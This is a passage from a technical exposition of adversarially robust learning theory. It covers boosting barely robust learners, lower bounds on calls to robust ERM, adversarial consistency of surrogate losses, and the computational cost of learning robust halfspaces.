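An earlier classifier in the list may answer first, but only if it gives the same label to every input within $r$ of $z$. Since $x$ is one of those inputs, the answer is the label that classifier gives to the unperturbed $x$. So the adversary can cause a mistake only if some classifier in the list mislabels $x$ itself, or if $x$ is among the few inputs on which none of them is robust.

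Each round covers at least a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining inputs, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of all inputs is left at the end. If each classifier has ordinary error of at most $\beta\varepsilon/2$ on the data it was trained for, the mislabelled inputs add at most another $\varepsilon/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method makes 37 calls, requires an ordinary error of at most 0.25%, and uses about 3,000 times as many examples as a single call.

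Blum and colleagues also prove that robustness on the original perturbation sets is not enough. They give a class for which a learner can achieve zero ordinary error and robustness on half of the inputs, but no learner can guarantee robust error below 1/2. Conversely, any learner with low robust error can be turned into a barely robust one for the larger sets, with $\beta$ slightly below 1/2.

The argument assumes that one target classifier labels every example correctly and predicts the same label throughout each perturbation set. The barely robust learner has a guarantee only on distributions for which such a classifier exists. The same classifier still meets both conditions when the data is restricted to the uncovered inputs, so the guarantee holds in every round.

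When the best robust error is positive, this method can fail in two ways. If 1% of the labels are random noise, an ordinary error of 0.25% may be impossible to reach. Conflicting examples cause problems in later rounds, because the method concentrates on inputs it has not yet covered. Suppose conflicting examples make up 5% of the distribution, and each round covers a tenth of the remaining ordinary inputs but none of the conflicting ones. After 28 rounds, half of the new training data consists of examples that no classifier can fit. Blum and colleagues give a variant for unlabelled data that uses a learner tolerant of a little label noise, but they study the problem in the realisable setting.

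### Fewer than d* calls to RERM can fail

With full access to RERM, order $d^*$ calls are enough when $R^* = 0$, and the agnostic learner that discards and boosts needs about $\log m$ times as many. Ordinary learning without an adversary needs only three calls, but robust learning can need more. Montasser proves that for every $d$, there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls can fail, however many examples it has. This result assumes that the learner knows the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns.

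The smallest case has $d = 1$ and $d^* = 3$. Every point has a default label, and at most one classifier disagrees with it. The points come in many blocks, each of which contains every combination of a default label and a disagreeing classifier in a scrambled order.

One classifier is the hidden target. For an example with label $y$, the adversary can use the points in one block that have default label $y$ and whose dissenter, if any, belongs to a random set. This set never contains the target but contains each other classifier with probability close to 1. The target therefore has zero robust error, and any other classifier fails on nearly every example. But the class is so large that many other classifiers fit the training sample by chance. RERM may return any of these, so a learner that calls it only twice almost certainly doesn't find the target.

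Suppose the two calls return $f_1$ and $f_2$. Every block contains these two points:

| | Point $p$: default 1, $f_1$ dissents | Point $q$: default 0, $f_2$ dissents |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Target and all others | 1 | 0 |

Neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ distinguishes $p$ from $q$, so the learner can't tell which is which in a block that didn't occur in training. The adversary moves an example with label 1 to $p$ and an example with label 0 to $q$. Whatever labels the learner gives the two points, it is wrong half the time on average. With a third classifier, the learner could label both points correctly, because at most one classifier is wrong at any point and the majority vote of any three is therefore right.

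For larger $d$, up to $2^d - 1$ classifiers can dissent at a point. If the learner has at most $d^* - 1 = 2(2^d-1)$ classifiers, half can dissent at $p$ and the other half at $q$, with the same result. With one more classifier, one of the two groups would be too large. For $d = 10$, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls. RERM's choices among tied classifiers could reveal something about the scrambling, but Montasser shows that so few answers carry too little information to matter across all the blocks.

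The average robust error in this construction is above 0.49, and for some class and distribution the robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. Since $R^* = 0$ on all these distributions, an agnostic learner must reach a robust error of $\varepsilon$ on them, just like a realisable one, so it can't always succeed with fewer than $d^*$ calls either. The bound applies to the hardest classes; for halfspaces under norm-bounded perturbations, one call is enough in both settings. The construction uses only $R^* = 0$, so it doesn't show whether a positive $R^*$ requires even more calls.

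## The computational cost: surrogate losses and halfspaces

So far we have treated RERM as an oracle that the learners call, without counting the time each call takes. Montasser notes that a fast implementation of RERM makes his realisable learner fast too. But Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, point out that minimising robust error is NP-hard for most classes, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time on every dataset. Practitioners instead minimise an easier loss, and theorists have looked for simple classes, mainly halfspaces, where exact or nearly exact minimisation is possible. In both cases the problem is easier when $R^* = 0$.

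### Surrogate losses when zero robust error is possible

A neural network gives each input $z$ a score $f(z)$, and the classifier outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the signed score $s$ be $f(z)$ for an example with label 1 and $-f(z)$ for one with label 0, so that a positive $s$ means a correct prediction. The robust loss depends only on whether the lowest signed score over $U(x)$ is positive. A small change to the network's weights usually leaves that sign unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it to improve the weights.

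A surrogate loss $\phi(s)$ instead falls gradually as the signed score rises. Two common choices are the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, and the hinge loss, $\max(1-s, 0)$. Both are convex, meaning that their graphs never bulge above a straight line between two of their points. Adversarial training tries to minimise the surrogate risk

$$R_\phi(f) = \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)} \phi(s)\Big].$$

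A robust mistake means that some signed score in $U(x)$ is 0 or lower, so the surrogate loss on that example is at least $\phi(0)$. It follows that

$$R_U(f) \le \frac{R_\phi(f)}{\phi(0)}.$$

For the logistic loss, $\phi(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so a surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees a robust error of at most about 1.4%. The inequality holds for every distribution, but it gives a strong guarantee only if the surrogate risk can get close to 0.

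It can whenever $R_{\text{all}}$, the lowest robust error of any function, is 0. If a classifier has zero robust error, we can assign it the score $M$ wherever it answers 1 and $-M$ wherever it answers 0. Its surrogate risk is then $\phi(M)$, which goes to 0 as $M$ grows. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proved that in this case every surrogate that works in ordinary learning also works under attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the inequality above as the rate.

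The same inequality applies to the average loss on a training set. One robust mistake among 50,000 examples adds at least $0.693/50{,}000$, or about 0.000014, to the average logistic loss. If the average is below this amount, the network makes no robust mistakes on the sample and is an exact solution of RERM, provided that the training attack found the worst perturbations. The realisable bagging guarantees require such an exact solution. No such test exists when $R^*$ is positive, because the lowest possible training loss is then unknown.

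### Two classes in the same place

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, each equally likely to have label 0 or 1, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.1. The adversary can then move any input to the position of any other. A constant classifier has robust error 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

Let $f_n$ give the score $1/n$ to the point 0.5 and $-1/n$ to every other point. The adversary moves examples with label 0 to the point 0.5 and examples with label 1 to any other point. The signed score is $-1/n$ in both cases, so $f_n$ has robust error 1 for every $n$. Its surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows.

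For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is also the lowest surrogate risk that any function can have. Even without an attack, a score of $c$ at some input costs $\phi(c)$ for one label and $\phi(-c)$ for the other, and convexity gives

$$\tfrac12\phi(c) + \tfrac12\phi(-c) \ge \phi(0).$$

The surrogate risk of $f_n$ therefore approaches the best possible value, while the robust error stays at twice the minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) adapt this example from Meunier and colleagues and work through it in any number of dimensions in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

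The surrogate can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. With the logistic loss, $f_{100}$ has a surrogate risk of 0.698, just above the minimum of 0.693. A constant score of 1 has a higher surrogate risk, 0.813, but half the robust error of $f_{100}$.

The problem also occurs for thresholds, so it does not require an isolated point with a different score, which may look artificial. On the conflicting pair from earlier, the threshold at 0.5 fails on both points under attack. If its scores are $-0.01$ on the left and $0.01$ on the right, its surrogate risk is again 0.698. Ordinary training is likely to choose this threshold because it classifies both unperturbed points correctly.

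Without an adversary, scores close to 0 are harmless when both labels are equally likely at an input, because either answer has the same ordinary error. Under attack, the score has to keep the same sign across a whole region, but a convex loss adds almost no penalty when scores close to 0 change sign.

### Losses that penalise scores near zero

A surrogate is adversarially consistent if, on every distribution, any sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has robust error approaching $R_{\text{all}}$. For an adversary who can move inputs by a fixed distance, Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this holds exactly when

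$$\inf_c\;\tfrac12\phi(c)+\tfrac12\phi(-c) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, a score of 0 must be strictly worse than a confident guess. No convex loss meets this condition. The ordinary sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{s})$, isn't convex, but it also fails because its average over the two labels is 1/2 for every score. Meunier and colleagues suggested shifting it right, to $1/(1+e^{s-\tau})$ with $\tau > 0$. With $\tau = 1$, the average loss is 0.73 at a score of 0 but still 0.5 for a very confident guess. They could not prove that such losses are adversarially consistent, but Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem shows that they are.

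Another loss that satisfies the condition is the $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(1-s/\rho, 0))$, which is 1 for negative signed scores, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at $\rho$. For this loss,

$$R_U(f) - R_{\text{all}} \;\le\; R_\phi(f) - \inf_g R_\phi(g).$$

The $\rho$-margin loss and the robust loss have the same lowest possible value. The $\rho$-margin loss is never below the robust loss, so $R_U(f) \le R_\phi(f)$ for every $f$, and the two losses become equal if we give any classifier the scores $\rho$ and $-\rho$.

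The computational problem remains. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat for confident mistakes, so gradient descent can get stuck there, much as it does with the robust loss. A fast algorithm that always got within 0.01 of the lowest $\rho$-margin risk over all functions would also get within 0.01 of $R_{\text{all}}$, so a loss with such a tight guarantee is in general no easier to minimise than robust error itself.

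Some disagreements in this literature arise because papers treat a score of exactly 0 differently. Meunier and colleagues point out that several papers count it as a mistake for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary. If a single input has both labels equally often, a score of 0 minimises the loss but has error 1, while always giving the same answer has error 1/2. In the examples above, a score of 0 counts as the answer 0, so the failure comes entirely from the adversary.

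### When convex losses still work

The convex losses fail in these examples because the two labels are exactly balanced. Suppose we change the conflicting pair so that the point with label 1 has probability 0.6. The best classifier now predicts 1 throughout the overlap and has robust error 0.4. The best logistic score there is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, with a surrogate risk of 0.673. Every classifier with a higher robust error has a surrogate risk of at least 0.693. So once training gets within 0.02 of the lowest surrogate risk, the robust error is 0.4, the lowest possible.

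Frank's 2025 theorem generalises this. It considers the data after an optimal attack, which here moves both points to the same place in the overlap. Suppose that at almost every attacked input the more common label has probability at least $\frac12+\alpha$. Then the excess robust error is at most

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0) - C_\phi(\alpha)}$$

times the excess surrogate risk, where $C_\phi(\alpha)$ is the lowest average surrogate loss at an input where the labels have probabilities $\frac12+\alpha$ and $\frac12-\alpha$. For the logistic loss, this gives the following factors:

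| Probability of the more common label after the attack | Excess robust error per unit of excess surrogate risk, at most |
|---|---|
| 100% ($R_{\text{all}} = 0$) | 1.44 |
| 75% | 20 |
| 60% | 130 |
| 51% | 13,000 |
| 50% | no bound |

The first row uses the simpler inequality for $R_{\text{all}} = 0$. Label noise alone doesn't make the factor large. If a quarter of the labels are wrong but the two regions of inputs are too far apart for an adversary to mix them, the second row applies. But an attack can make a distribution with clearly favoured labels nearly balanced, and Frank leaves open which distributions avoid this.

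An earlier paper, Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an exact condition for distributions with a density. A convex loss that works in ordinary learning works under attack on such a distribution if and only if the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't matter. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them is also best. For example, when the points 0.4 and 0.6 have disjoint perturbation sets at radius 0.05, any labelling of the gap between the sets is equally good. At radius 0.15, with equal probabilities, the thresholds at 0.45 and 0.6 both reach robust error 1/2, but the threshold at 0.5 lies between them and has robust error 1. (To give this example a density, we can spread each point over a tiny interval.)

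For two equally common normal distributions with the same spread, the best classifier is unique in this sense exactly when the radius is less than half the distance between the means. In the earlier example with means at −4 and 4, convex losses therefore work at every radius below 4, even though the best robust error is always positive. At radius 4, both constant classifiers are optimal.

The guarantee becomes very weak near that point. Frank's 2025 paper gives a bound for distributions where some attacked inputs are almost balanced but almost none are exactly balanced. For two overlapping normal distributions and the logistic loss, the bound shrinks roughly like the fourth root of the excess surrogate risk, so halving the bound on robust error requires reducing the excess surrogate risk about 16-fold. The constant in the bound also grows without limit as the radius approaches half the distance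 between the means. Nobody knows whether this rate is the best possible.

For images, an inconsistent loss is probably not the main reason for high robust error. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues fails on 26% of attacked test images. Under the usual extension of the logistic loss to ten classes, every mistake has a loss of at least 0.693, so the network's robust surrogate risk on the test set is at least 0.18. If some function had a robust error of 1%, suitable scores would give it a surrogate risk of at most about 0.08. So if the lowest possible robust error is as small as the evidence on image distances suggests, the network's surrogate risk is also far from optimal. Better data, larger networks or better training would then matter more than a different loss.

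### Choosing the cut-off after training

Li and Telgarsky found a simpler remedy for convex losses. The functions $f_n$ have robust error 1 only because the classifier's cut-off is a score of exactly 0. With any cut-off above $1/n$, the classifier always predicts the label 0, which is optimal in that example.

In general, the surrogate risk of a score function is a weighted sum of its robust errors at all possible cut-offs, with different weights for mistakes on the two labels. If the surrogate risk is nearly minimal, only a narrow range of cut-offs near 0 can be bad. For the logistic loss, Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that the best cut-off has an excess robust error of at most

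$$1.23\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate risk}}.$$

An excess surrogate risk of 0.005, as for $f_{100}$, guarantees an excess robust error of at most 0.087. To guarantee at most 0.01, training has to get within about 0.00007 of the lowest surrogate risk. Unlike Frank's bounds, this bound doesn't need unequal labels or a unique best classifier, and it covers general perturbation sets under mild conditions.

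The theorem only guarantees that a good cut-off exists. A learner can choose one by attacking held-out data, as Hanneke and Shaeiri do for bagged votes. Choosing it this way takes far less computation than training a network with a non-convex loss.

Li and Telgarsky also show that adversarial training can reach the lowest surrogate risk of any function. Their networks have one hidden layer, and training stops early, while the weights are still close to their random starting values. The proof compares the trained network with an arbitrary reference network, so it works even when zero robust error is impossible. With enough data, a suitable network and a good cut-off, the robust error gets arbitrarily close to $R_{\text{all}}$.

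The result does not closely match practice, because it assumes that every training step uses the worst possible perturbation. It also covers only the phase before adversarially trained networks start to overfit. Still, it gives an agnostic guarantee for a form of adversarial training without calling RERM.

### Restricted classes

The comparison so far uses the best surrogate risk over all functions, but a learner minimises this risk over a particular class of score functions. Limiting the size of the scores can be a problem even when $R^* = 0$.

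Suppose the point 0.6 has label 1 and probability 0.9, the point 0.4 has label 0 and probability 0.1, and the radius is 0.05. Let the class contain the score functions $f(z) = z - b$ for every $b$. With $b = 0.5$, the classifier has zero robust error, but its lowest signed score on each example is 0.05, so its hinge loss is 0.95. With $b = -0.45$, the loss falls to 0 on the common point and rises to 1.9 on the rare one, for an average of 0.19. This is the lowest surrogate risk in the class, but the classifier mislabels the rare point, so its robust error is 0.1.

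If the learner can also choose the slope, $f(z) = 20(z-0.5)$ brings the hinge loss to 0. Without an adversary, a slope of 10 would be enough. The adversary can move each point halfway to the boundary, so the slope must be twice as large. Limits on the weights, which practitioners often use to reduce overfitting, can therefore do more harm in robust learning.

Awasthi and colleagues study several classes of functions with bounded weights, including linear functions and networks with one hidden layer. They show that the convex losses common in adversarial training fail as surrogates for important classes of this kind. Even losses that pass a standard test at each input can fail over the whole distribution, as their simulations confirm. They prove positive results for versions of the $\rho$-margin loss when a member of the class attains the lowest surrogate risk and some general conditions hold.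 These results do not require the robust error to be 0.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (December 2025) bounds the excess robust error of linear functions and one-hidden-layer networks by their excess $\rho$-margin risk, up to terms that depend on the class. It also shows that no useful bound of this kind holds for convex or sigmoid losses when training uses the worst perturbation of each example.

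### Fitting a robust halfspace

For linear scores, the robust loss has a simple form. With labels $y \in \{+1, -1\}$, a halfspace predicts the sign of $w\cdot x - b$. If the adversary can move inputs by at most $r$, the worst perturbation lowers the signed score $y(w\cdot x - b)$ by exactly $r\|w\|_*$. Here $\|w\|_*$ is the length of $w$ if movement is measured by straight-line distance (L2), and the sum of the absolute values of the weights if it is measured by the largest change in any feature (L∞).

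If some halfspace robustly fits the sample, we can scale it so that

$$y_i(w\cdot x_i - b) \ge r\|w\|_* + 1 \quad\text{for every example } i.$$

The values of $w$ and $b$ that satisfy these conditions form a convex set, so standard algorithms can find a solution quickly. For L∞ the problem is a linear program, with 6,145 unknowns and 16,144 constraints for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. A solution is an exact output of RERM, and such an output is enough to learn halfspaces under these perturbations.

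More general perturbation sets give one constraint for every permitted perturbation, possibly infinitely many. Instead of listing them all, a solver can propose a halfspace, look for a perturbation that the halfspace misclassifies, add that constraint and try again. The ellipsoid method does this with a guaranteed limit on the number of rounds. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the perturbation sets for efficient learning when $R^* = 0$. Roughly, there must be an efficient way to attack a given halfspace or confirm that no attack succeeds.

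When no halfspace fits the sample, the constraints have no common solution. The solver detects this but doesn't determine which examples to misclassify. Minimising the hinge loss keeps the training problem convex and easy to solve, but a few mislabelled examples far from the boundary can have such large losses that the solution moves away from the halfspace with the fewest robust mistakes.

### Random label noise

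A positive $R^*$ doesn't always make the computation hard. Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct on all the clean data, and then noise flips each label independently with probability $\eta < 1/2$. That halfspace fails exactly on the flipped examples, so $R^* = \eta$. The 2020 paper by Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro also gives an efficient algorithm for this case, for perturbations bounded in any of the usual norms.

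A suitable convex loss shows why this is possible. For simplicity, take halfspaces through the origin with $\|w\|_* \le 1$, and suppose that the target's signed scores on the clean labels are all at least $r$. Let

$$\phi(s) = \begin{cases}(1-\eta)(1 - s/r) & \text{if } s \le r,\\ \eta\,(1-s/r) & \text{if } s > r.\end{cases}$$

A high score is good if the label is clean and bad if it is flipped. Above $r$, the slopes are chosen so that these two effects cancel on average. With $\eta = 0.1$, the average loss at an input depends on its signed score for the clean label as follows:

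| Signed score for the clean label | Average loss |
|---|---|
| $r$ or more | 0.18 |
| $r/2$ | 0.54 |
| $0$ | 0.90 |
| $-r$ | 1.62 |

The target reaches the minimum loss of 0.18 at every input. If the learner finds a halfspace whose average loss is within 0.0036 of this minimum, at most 1% of inputs can have a clean score of $r/2$ or less, because the loss at each such input is at least 0.36 above the minimum. This halfspace therefore has a robust error of at most $\eta + 0.01$ against an adversary with radius $r/2$. If $\eta$ is unknown, the learner can try a fine grid of values and compare the resulting halfspaces on held-out data.

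The argument assumes the noise rate is the same everywhere. If an adversary or an unknown process determines which labels change, the losses no longer cancel, and a few badly placed examples can pull the solution in the wrong direction.

### Arbitrary noise

In the fully agnostic setting, halfspaces are hard to learn even without an adversary. In 2006, Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman and colleagues, showed that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits 51% of the examples, even when another fits 99% of them.

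Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi therefore aim for a weaker guarantee in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). The learner competes with the best halfspace at radius $r$, but its own halfspace only has to withstand perturbations of a slightly smaller radius, $(1-\nu)r$. Its robust error may also be up to $1+c$ times that of the best halfspace, plus $\varepsilon$.

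A version of the perceptron shows where the running time comes from. The halfspaces pass through the origin, and the inputs are scaled to length at most 1. Starting from $w = 0$, the learner repeatedly picks an example on which the current halfspace fails at the smaller radius and adds $y_i x_i$ to $w$.

If the best halfspace, with unit weights $w^*$, robustly fits that example, the update adds at least $r$ to $w\cdot w^*$. Once $w$ is long, the update increases its length by at most about $(1-\nu)r$. But $w\cdot w^*$ can't exceed the length of $w$, so only on the order of $1/(\nu^2r^2)$ such updates are possible.

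If $R^* = 0$, the best halfspace fits every example, so every update helps. With $r = 0.1$ and $\nu = 1/2$, the learner finishes after about 400 updates, ignoring constants.

If $R^*$ is positive, the learner may pick an example that the best halfspace also gets wrong, and the update can undo earlier progress. As long as the learner's error is more than $1+c$ times the best, a randomly chosen failure is useful with probability at least $c/(1+c)$, which is 1/3 for $c = 1/2$. The learner can restart until every choice in a run is useful, but with $r = 0.1$ a run needs about 400 useful updates, so this could take about $3^{400}$, or $10^{191}$, runs. With $r = 1/2$, about 16 useful updates are enough, and this could take about 43 million runs.

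For L2 perturbations, the total time is of order

$$(1/c)^{O(1/(\nu^2r^2))}$$

times a polynomial in the number of features and $1/\varepsilon$. The number of features doesn't appear in the exponent, so for a fixed radius the algorithm is efficient even in high dimensions.

For L∞ perturbations, with features between −1 and 1, the corresponding online algorithms need more updates, by a factor of about $\log p$ for $p$ features. The time becomes

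$$p^{\,O(\log(1/c)/(\nu^2r^2))},$$

again times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. With $r = \nu = c = 1/2$ and the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, the 43 million runs turn into about $10^{61}$. At the usual attack radius of 0.031, $1/r^2$ alone is about 1,000.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi prove a nearly matching hardness result and conclude that L∞ perturbations are computationally harder than L2. This gap disappears when $R^* = 0$, because both norms lead to convex problems that standard solvers handle. The hardness result applies only to proper learners, so it doesn't rule out a faster improper one.
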